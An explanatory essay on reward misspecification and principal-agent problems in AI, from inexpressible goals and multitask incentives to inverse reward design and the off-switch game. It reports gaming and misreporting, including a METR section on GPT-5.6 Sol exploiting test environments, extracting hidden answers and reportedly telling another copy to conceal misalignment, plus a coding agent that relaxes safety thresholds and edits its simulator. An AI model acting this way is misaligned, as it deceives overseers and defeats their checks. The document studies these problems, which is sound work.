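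Some goals that no reward function can express cause no problem in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* discusses a case from Abel and colleagues in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward function can rank one policy above the other, but the agent behaves identically under both.

To find out how common inexpressible goals are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of these sets had no Markov reward that could express them. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Real goals are not random sets of policies, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often designers will meet the problem. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable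 reward if one exists and reports when none does.

The bank has several ways around the limit. It could choose one of the acceptable policies itself and reward only that one. This is enough if it doesn't care which policy it gets, but not if it wants the software to find out whether lending in these districts is profitable. It could also include the previous decision in the state and reward the software for repeating it. This makes the reward Markov again, but the number of states grows quickly as the state includes more past decisions. A rule about the last ten yes-or-no decisions multiplies the number of states by up to 1,024.

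The bank could also use more than one reward. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a list of Markov rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in a given state. One reward could give +1 for each approval in A and −1 for each in B, and the other could do the reverse. Ignoring discounting, both average zero if the software treats the districts alike, and one of them is negative if it doesn't. The bank can therefore require that neither average be negative, but an algorithm that maximises a single number would have to be modified to enforce this.

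Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. A designer who trains a robot for one room may thus need a different reward for the next, even if her goal stays the same. This matters when she doesn't know where the robot will work.

### Several principals and people outside the contract

So far the principal has been one person with one goal. But a system often serves several people, or affects others who had no part in designing it. Suppose the owner of the box robots wants them to work at night. She gains 4 for each hour they work, and h hours of noise cost her neighbour h². A welfare function that gives the neighbour's loss a weight of w is

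W(h) = 4h − w·h²,

which is highest at h = 2/w. With equal weights, the robots should work for two hours. Doubling the neighbour's weight reduces this to one hour, and a weight of 1/4 raises it to eight, which is the whole night. If the reward leaves out the neighbour, w is zero and the robots also work all night.

Asking the owner and the neighbour what they prefer does not determine w, because the owner always prefers more hours and the neighbour fewer. The sizes of the gain and loss don't determine it either, because the units are arbitrary. Measuring the neighbour's loss in units half as large would double it to 2h², and equal weights would then give one hour instead of two. If we fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, the scale of the fitted rewards would reflect how consistently that person chooses, not how much the noise matters to them.

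Relying on prices does not avoid the choice. In principle, the neighbour could pay the owner to keep the robots quiet. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a perfect market maximises a welfare function that weights people by what they own at the start. A poor neighbour could offer little for a quiet night, so his sleep would count for little. Society can get a different outcome by changing what people start with, but it then has to decide which outcome it wants. Drawing on work by the economists Arrow and Sen, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that no coherent social welfare function can rest only on each person's assessment of his own utility. Such a function also needs a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with that judgement.

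Stańczak and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. They treat training as an incomplete contract and look at how societies deal with such contracts. They propose using social norms, welfare economics and explicit rules, such as a written list of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. They too conclude that a welfare function for language models requires collective decisions about which values come first.

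One of the economic tools they recommend is Pareto efficiency, which holds when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. This can rule out wasteful choices, but it often doesn't determine which of the remaining choices to make. In the night shift example, every schedule from zero to eight hours is Pareto efficient, because any change harms either the owner or the neighbour.

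The same paper also presents an objection to its own use of contracts as a starting point. A contract suggests a simple agreement between the parties, whereas the aims of a widely used model are politically contested. Treating vague objectives as gaps in a contract also makes them look like missing information that a designer should supply. On the alternative view, they give the people who use a model in a school or hospital a chance to help decide what it should optimise. Stańczak and colleagues therefore call for tools that let these people take part in the decision. Such tools would broaden the group that chooses w, but doctors and patients may want different weights, so the group would still need a rule for settling disagreements.

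In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is always a matter of degree and relative to particular people. A system may be misaligned because its objective is a poor proxy, because people can't observe or verify what it does, or because it serves some principals at the expense of others. Solving one problem may leave the others in place or make them worse. LaCroix calls the people who build, regulate, use or profit from a system "shareholders" and the people it affects "stakeholders". The two groups can overlap, but he expects the most serious conflicts when they don't, as with the owner of the robots and her neighbour.

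His main example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Its developers use past arrests as a proxy for crime, but arrests also depend on where police have patrolled. The software therefore sends more police to areas that they already patrol heavily, which leads to more arrests there and appears to confirm the prediction. This harms residents, who have little opportunity to inspect or correct the software.

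LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He contrasts them with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a narrow goal that few people dispute. His expectation is plausible, but he presents it as a structural claim and does not test it. His own policing example shows that a system with a narrow task can cause severe conflict, so the range of people a system affects may matter more than the range of things it can do.

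Two of his other arguments go too far. He claims that "human values", meaning values that everyone shares, are too abstract to guide a system. That may be true, but a designer could also combine conflicting values by weighting them or holding a vote. The designer would then have something to aim for, but would have to justify the method. He also claims that nobody can measure misalignment with a complex goal, because a reliable measure would provide a better objective. But a measure can be too slow or expensive for training and still be good enough for an occasional audit.

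LaCroix concludes that alignment requires continuing governance. Regulators and review boards can limit which goals a system may pursue, audits and reporting rules can reveal what it does, and public consultation can give the people it affects a say. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure for settling their differences. LaCroix accepts that this could reduce conflict over who decides, but argues that it would not correct poor proxies or make systems easier to monitor. The owner and her neighbour, for example, might accept a mediator's ruling that the noise must stay below a certain level. The robots would still need a reward that measures noise as the neighbour hears it, and he would need a way to check that they keep to the limit.

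## What happens when an incomplete reward is optimised

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards leave things out for much the same reasons as contracts do. The harm from an omission depends on what the agent gives up to raise its reward. Economists first studied this problem in workers who have several duties.

### Several tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Supporters of such pay expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover. Both may be right, because incentive pay affects how people divide their time as well as how hard they work.

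Suppose a teacher is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage, and to divide them as the school asks, but dislikes every hour beyond that. The value to the school is the hours he spends on basic skills multiplied by the hours he spends on curiosity, so four hours on each are worth 16. If the school adds a bonus for scores on a test of basic skills, even a tiny one makes him spend all his time on those skills, because both tasks are equally tiring. A larger bonus might persuade him to work ten hours, but the value to the school would still be 0 because he spends none of them on curiosity, so the school does best with the fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom use this kind of reasoning to explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of output and their workers respond strongly to incentives.

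The result depends on how much the school needs the untested task. If the value were the sum of the hours, it would be 8 under the fixed wage and 10 under the larger bonus. Holmström and Milgrom conclude more generally that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the other activities competing for the worker's time become harder to measure.

Holmström and Milgrom also consider changing the job instead of the pay. A factory worker on piece rates may abuse his machine, much as the software in the earlier example let its machine wear out. If the firm gives maintenance to somebody else, it can keep the piece rates. An employer can also forbid activities that compete with the hard-to-measure work. Holmström and Milgrom argue that this is why firms rely on rules where they can't assess performance well.

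A fixed wage has no direct counterpart in reinforcement learning. The teacher was willing to teach on a fixed wage, but a constant reward gives an untrained policy nothing to learn from. The closest counterpart is probably starting with a language model that already behaves reasonably and keeping it close to that behaviour during reward training.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that pay based on something other than the principal's objective will not in general produce the first-best outcome, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Renting the machine to a repairman who was indifferent to risk solved the moral hazard problem because the owner cared only about the machine's earnings. If she also cared about something the earnings left out, he would have no reason to provide it. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes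 a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. For example, a very short arithmetic test is risky because luck affects the score, and it is distorted if the school also wants children to write well. Lengthening the test would reduce the risk but not the distortion.

### Two qualities and a fixed amount of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. The agent's output has several qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities. Wang and Huang assume that it behaves as if it gave these weights to them:

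- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)w for a quality that it leaves out

Here w is the principal's weight for the quality, r is the quality's weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the principal's goals.

Suppose an agent divides one unit of effort between two qualities, both with w = 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split is best for the principal and gives a value of √½ + √½ ≈ 1.414. Now suppose the evaluation covers only the first quality, with r = 1, and λ = ½. The agent's weights are then 1 and ½. At the agent's optimum, moving a little effort from one quality to the other must leave its weighted total unchanged, which requires 1/√e₁ = ½/√e₂. The agent therefore spends four times as much effort on the measured quality as on the other.

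| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The principal loses 5% of the best achievable value when λ is 0.5 and 23% when it is 0.9. In this example she can never lose more than 29%.

Wang and Huang claim that reward hacking is inevitable whatever the training method, and that their proof rests on axioms no alignment researcher should deny. The axioms are that output has more than one quality, that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the output, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its resources are finite. But the proof also needs a separate assumption, the formula for the agent's weights, and the result follows mostly from that formula. The agent's weight divided by the principal's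 is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and larger for every measured one, so the agent must shift effort toward the measured qualities.

The axioms alone do not imply any distortion. A single score equal to the sum of the two qualities has fewer dimensions than the output, yet an agent that maximises it still splits its effort evenly. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang argue that a single score can steer the agent in only one direction, but one direction is enough if it is the right one, and the principal's objective in their model is also a single number. As in Baker's account, distortion depends on how well the score matches the objective. The difficulty of constructing a score that gives every quality the right weight supports their conclusion better than counting dimensions does.

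The proof also assumes that effort on one quality does not improve the others. If it does, under-investment can disappear even when the qualities are imperfectly correlated. Wang and Huang accept that effort can spill over, but write that some under-investment will remain unless the correlation is perfect. As a counterexample, suppose effort on the first quality counts half as much towards the second as direct effort, so that the second quality is √(e₂ + ½e₁). The principal would then want all the effort to go to the first quality, for a value of about 1.71, and the agent puts it all there.

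The principal's loss also depends on the fixed budget of effort, under which every gain in the measured quality reduces the unmeasured one. A system that can spend longer on a task might improve the measured quality without neglecting the other. The principal loses nothing if both qualities reach a ceiling before the effort runs out, as they might with an easy question.

Wang and Huang's other main claim is that hacking gets worse without limit as agents acquire more tools. Tools can interact in pairs, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly, so the share of qualities evaluated falls towards zero. They conclude that the distortion must grow, but this does not follow in their own model. With many equally important qualities, square-root production and λ at one half, the principal loses 5.1% of the best achievable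 value if the evaluation covers half the qualities, 3.5% if a tenth and 0.5% if a hundredth. The agent still puts four times as much effort into each measured quality as into each unmeasured one, but when few are measured, this diverts little effort from the rest. The loss could grow if λ increased with the number of tools, but that would be a further assumption.

They also propose a distortion index, the agent's weight for a quality divided by the principal's, to predict before release which qualities a system will neglect. They say that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. But when r is ½ in the two-quality example, the measured quality has an index of 0.75 and still gets 69% of the effort, because the other quality's index is only 0.5. A designer would have to compare the indices with each other rather than with 1.

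### How to test the inevitability claim

The paper contains no experiments, but one it suggests is to vary the agent's budget and check whether its choices satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a consistency condition from consumer theory. If they don't, no fixed objective could explain them, which would count against the model. Passing the test would be only weak evidence for the model, since an agent that completely shared the principal's goals would also pass.

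Wang and Huang would estimate λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. This works for a worker who slacks when nobody is looking. But a language model that learned to flatter people during training may flatter them whether or not it is being evaluated, and the estimate would be zero even though training had distorted its behaviour.

A more direct test would be to train copies of one model on rewards that cover different qualities, and have independent judges score the qualities each reward leaves out. The theory predicts that a quality will suffer when the reward omits it. If omitted qualities held steady or improved during training, this would suggest that spillovers matter more than competition for effort. Wang and Huang also predict that the same model will do worse on unmeasured qualities when it has more tools. But a task with more tools may simply be harder,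 so researchers would have to separate that effect from the effect of the reward, for example by running the same comparison on a copy without reward training.

Even if the claim passed these tests, the losses in this model are limited. The agent can neglect a quality but cannot reduce it below zero, so the principal is always better off with the agent than without one. Quadrupling the effort doubles the value at any λ, so a more capable agent is always an improvement.

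### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that can also use up things that existed before it started. The paper describes the world by L attributes. The principal wants all of them to be high, but limited resources prevent them from all being high at once. The reward covers only J of the attributes, where J < L. The agent changes the world gradually until the reward is as high as it can be.

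Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Her utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. If the agent shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, and she stops it when all four attributes are at 5, her utility rises to 20. If she lets it finish, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and her utility drops to 14.1, which is less than she started with.

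This is the square-root example scaled up to four qualities and 100 units of effort, and the final loss is again 29% of the best achievable value. The loss can be much larger when lacking something does harm, rather than just providing no benefit. Suppose an app divides two hours of a person's day between videos (a hours) and contact with friends (b hours), and the principal's utility is log a + log b. The best split is an hour of each, which gives a utility of 0. If the reward covers only the videos, the agent keeps moving time to them. Utility drops to about −1.7 when six minutes with friends remain and −3.9 when 36 seconds remain, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero. The gain from the extra videos is never more than 0.69.

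Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives the conditions for this. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result must be either impossible or bad. Then for any u, however low, there is a threshold B such that if the minimum of at least one omitted attribute is below B, optimising the reward eventually brings utility down to u or less. This holds for every continuous reward that increases with the attributes it covers, and for every optimisation method that takes the reward to its highest value.

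The proof compares two states. The first has the highest reward among the possible states with a utility of at least u, and compactness guarantees that such a state exists. The second is reached by slightly lowering an omitted attribute, which frees resources to raise an attribute that the reward covers. The second state therefore has a higher reward than the first, so its utility must be below u. An agent that maximises the reward will reach a state with a reward at least as high as the second state's, so the utility of that state must also be below u.

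The theorem's compactness condition fails, for example, if utility is x + y and the constraint is that x + y cannot exceed zero. The agent can then raise x for ever and lower y by the same amount without making the principal worse off. The possible states with zero utility form an endless line, so the set is unbounded. The converse of the theorem also holds, so whenever compactness fails, some incomplete reward can be optimised fully while utility keeps returning to at least some fixed level.

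The loss is "unbounded" only in the sense that it becomes arbitrarily large as the floor gets lower. For any given floor it is finite. A website's diversity, for example, can fall no lower than a single topic, which may be bad without being a disaster. The theorem also assumes that lowering any attribute the principal cares about frees resources the agent can use. A robot does save time by not walking round a vase, but many things people value have nothing to do with a particular agent's task, and the agent would gain nothing by damaging them. The assumption is more plausible for an agent that can put almost anything to use.

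### Limiting impact and updating the reward

If the agent leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, the loss disappears. The principal can then write a reward that matches her preferences over the remaining attributes, given the current state of the omitted ones, and any increase in reward benefits her. However, this also prevents useful trades. The website starts with all its resources in use, so the agent cannot improve anything without changing diversity or well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is difficult to make an agent preserve many attributes that nobody has listed.

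The other solution is to keep changing the reward. The principal checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the agent a new reward or switches it off. This isn't enough by itself, because before her first check the agent might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward. If she has to guard against that, she can only switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes from the omitted attributes only what it can use to raise the others.

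With an efficient agent, the principal should reward the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by the resources this requires. In the app example, the sensitivity of each activity is 1 divided by its hours, so an extra minute adds the most utility when it goes to the activity with the least time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, as long as the world does not change too much between checks, every increase in such a reward also increases the principal's utility. At the next check, she recalculates the sensitivities and changes the reward if necessary. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

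Combining the two methods reaches the best possible state. In each round, the reward covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent leaves the others unchanged. On the website, the agent might first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. In the next round, it might trade well-being for engagement, which raises utility to 20.

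The principal must still see all the attributes, including those she finds hard to measure, and judge which of them matter most at the moment. She must also check often enough and keep the power to change the reward. But she only has to compare small changes to the current state of the world, which is much easier than writing down how she would value every state it might reach.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

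*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* asks how much information a reward must contain to be safe if it depends only on outcomes and the designer fixes it in advance. One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent relaxes the safety thresholds and then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid this trick, but there are too many others to list.

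The paper compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot whose neural network has random weights will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward may rearrange the whole world to get it. The paper calls an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. Let V be the threshold and ε roughly the value of optimising a random reward. To stay above the threshold, the reward must contain at least

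D/p

bits of information about what the designer wants. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. It increases as ε gets smaller, that is, as good outcomes become harder to hit by accident. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If p is small, most of the outcomes that the designer has marked as safe will turn out to be unattainable, and she needs to mark about 1/p of them to be confident of having one that the agent can reach.

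Whether the bound is prohibitive depends on these numbers. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p at one in a billion, it is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is an ordinary amount of data. The paper reaches far larger totals by suggesting that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent could take terabytes. But D measures the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description requires. If one outcome in 2¹⁰⁰ were safe, D would be only about 49 bits. However, p could be far below one in a billion if an outcome means an exact record of everything that happens. The paper estimates neither D nor p from data.

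The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of any other, so a designer who marks one blackout as terrible has given no information about a nearly identical blackout. A second version lets her judge clusters of similar outcomes at once. According to the paper, this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems less convincing for a broad cluster such as "the grid keeps running", since an engineer can nearly always reach one of its many outcomes. However, a cluster that broad would also include outcomes in which something else had gone badly wrong.

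### Optimising less

The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. The agent now maximises its reward times a number λ, minus a penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy. This λ measures the pressure to optimise and is unrelated to Wang and Huang's. For any limit above zero on how much information the reward can contain, there is a reward within that limit and a positive λ that leave the designer better off than the starting policy does. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't specify which λ to use, and the designer's actual reward may not be one that works.

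Developers already limit optimisation by penalising a language model for drifting from its original behaviour and by stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed why this can help in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained others to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against one of the imitations, the language model's score from the stand-in first rose and then fell, as the designer's utility did in the website example.

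A designer who watches only the reward cannot tell when she has passed the peak, because the reward keeps rising, so she needs an occasional independent audit of the results to decide when to stop. A strong penalty can also weaken the effect of a good reward. In the earlier example of the political prompt, it kept an honest reward from changing the model's answer much. More generally, limiting the harm an agent can do with a bad reward also limits how much it can achieve with a good one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* therefore suggests continuing to learn what people want while the agent is working, partly by having it ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

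### Cheating on tests

Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. This went further than neglecting untested skills, because the scores no longer measured the tested skills either. Language models can similarly exploit automated tests of their code, and *ImpossibleBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, measures how readily they do so.

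In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that show how much this can affect a measurement. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimated the length of task that it completes half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon. METR counts as cheating any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

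| How METR treated detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to get a high score, which is not what METR wanted to measure. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve the task properly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. Other benchmark results and the general trend led METR to believe that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

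METR's results are good evidence that reward hacking is a practical problem in advanced systems, but only weak evidence that it is inevitable. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, so the rate varies between models. It also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect the rate. The results don't show which training rewards produced the behaviour, because METR tested a finished model.

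The examples do not fit Wang and Huang's main model very well either. In that model, an agent moves effort from unmeasured qualities to measured ones, while this agent bypassed the measurement. In two related conjectures that they have not fully proved, Wang and Huang suggest that above some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that over some range a more capable agent may then be worse for the principal. Incidents that OpenAI reported to METR are closer to this behaviour, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

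METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but says the review did not change its conclusions. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, because this could teach a model to hide its intentions. For the same reason, METR would not necessarily be reassured by a later model that misbehaved much less. Training might have made that model better at avoiding detection, which METR says pre-release testing cannot rule out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

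## Treating the stated reward as evidence of the principal's goals

An agent that maximises an incomplete reward treats it as a full statement of what the principal wants. It could instead infer what a designer who wrote that reward probably wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) compares this inference with the way people understand speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The context of a reward includes the other rewards the designer could have written and the situations she had in mind.

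### Inferring the goal behind a reward

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer tends to state rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let ν be the reward parameters she states and w the weights in her true goal. Each trajectory has features, such as the number of steps on grass, and its true value is the sum of these features weighted by w. Let φ(ν) be the average features of the trajectories that an agent trained on ν produces in the training environment. The behaviour that ν leads to is then worth w·φ(ν) to the designer, and she states ν with probability

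P(ν | w) = exp(β w·φ(ν)) / Z(w).

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(ν′)) over every reward ν′ she could have stated. The number β measures her skill, as it did for *PARL*'s simulated teachers, so a larger β means that she picks the best reward more reliably. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of each true goal:

P(w | ν) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(ν)) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the agent's prior, its belief before it sees the reward.

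For example, suppose a robot can reach its target by a dirt path or by a short cut across a lawn. If the designer cares about the grass, the dirt path is worth 3 more to her. If she doesn't, the short cut is worth 1 more because it is faster. She can state a reward that penalises crossing grass or one that ignores it, and she states the one that penalises it. With β = 1, a designer who cares would do this with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%, and one who doesn't would do it with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%. If the two kinds of designer were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she cares rises from 50% to 78%.

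Now suppose the robot meets lava, which was absent from the training environment and has a weight of zero in the stated reward. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in training. A designer who thinks lava harmful was therefore just as likely to state this reward as one who thinks it harmless, so the weight of zero is no evidence about whether lava is harmful. If the two possibilities were equally likely before, they still are. Crossing the lava gains 1 if it is harmless, because the route is shorter, and loses 100 if it is harmful. The expected value of crossing is ½·1 − ½·100 = −49.5, so the robot goes round, whereas a robot that took the stated reward literally would cross.

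The robot in this example is cautious because of its prior. A robot that initially put the chance of harm below 1 in 101 would cross, and nothing in its training could correct that belief.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make their agents more cautious than this by having them sample possible goals from P(w | ν) and choose the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. If lava were equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, an agent that maximised expected value would be indifferent to it, while theirs would avoid it. The drawback is that their agents also avoid unforeseen benefits, such as a pot of gold that the designer didn't think to mention.

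According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the agent can make this inference only if it knows the training environment, the set of rewards the designer chose from, and how an agent turns a reward into behaviour. The inference also takes a lot of computation, because calculating Z(w) requires working out the behaviour that every possible reward would produce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w) with a sample of rewards. Alternatively, their agent treats the trained behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour.

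### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. In the simplest test, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had not considered what reward weight to give it. Another test imitated reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. In both tests, robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In the two-sensor test, they headed for the squares that both sensors identified as the target.

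In two harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, and each square was described by 50 numbers. When the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, the method still helped. When she instead trained a classifier and attached rewards to its labels, every method did worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, and the robot then had to recognise that the label was unreliable.

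These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but the designers were simulated too. Real designers may repeat the same mistake, which the formula treats as independent slips. The true goal must also be among the goals the agent considers possible. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis (2021), describes a version in which the designer states a separate reward for each of several environments and the agent combines the evidence. He reports a study with human participants in which this version reduced their mental effort and still worked well in new situations. It offers one way to update rewards repeatedly, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

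### A shared goal that only one party knows

In inverse reward design, the principal states a reward and the agent interprets it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem in which both act throughout. A human and a robot share an environment, see each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on goal parameters w. Only the human knows w, but both know the prior probability of each value. Researchers also call this kind of problem an assistance game.

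The thesis places these games within the principal-agent tradition, with the human as principal and the robot as agent. Because the two share a reward, any conflict between them comes only from what the robot doesn't know, and neither needs a separate incentive to communicate. The human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, since a robot that knows the human's goal earns more of that reward.

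Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as if nobody were watching, so it leaves out any teaching by the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about office supplies. A paperclip is worth w to the human and a staple 1 − w, and the robot considers every w between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

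Suppose w is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values the items about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever w is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. But averaged over all values of w, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes her choice only when the two items are almost equally valuable.

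Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid with 500 randomly chosen goals. A simulated human steered the robot for half the time, and the robot then acted alone from a random position. A human who only collected reward went to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. In their illustrated example, a human who was teaching the robot visited both good areas. Teaching was better on all three measures, including how much reward the robot later missed.

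Real people may find this kind of teaching difficult. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that ordinary demonstrations could be easier to give, because teaching well requires thinking about how the robot learns as well as about the task.

Solving the game is also difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that one can treat it as a partially observable MDP, in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the state. But at each step, this decision-maker has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for every goal she might have. With five actions and ten possible goals, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows everything relevant to reduce the work by an exponential factor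 while still finding the best solution. The method also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational.

### When the teacher and the learner disagree about the code

The robot can misread a human who teaches differently than it expects. In the thesis's simulated kitchen, this did little harm, and a robot that expected the human to teach still did well with one who simply cooked. Even the cooks who taught were mainly trying to make the meal, and they taught mostly by choosing between equally good next steps.

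The risk is greater when actions serve only to communicate. Suppose a human and a robot are trying out coffees to find the one she likes, and only she can taste them. She could ask for the same coffee again after a good cup and a different one after a bad cup. The reverse code would be just as informative. If she uses one code and the robot expects the other, it will learn to serve the coffee she likes least. Hadfield-Menell shows that such codes can perform optimally when both sides use the same one and arbitrarily badly when they don't.

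### Why an uncertain agent may accept an off switch

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can change this. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It can act at once, which in the model includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

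Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to U being 10 and 0.2 to U being −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows U allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so waiting is worth 8 on average. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the switch alone, because the human will use it only to prevent a bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

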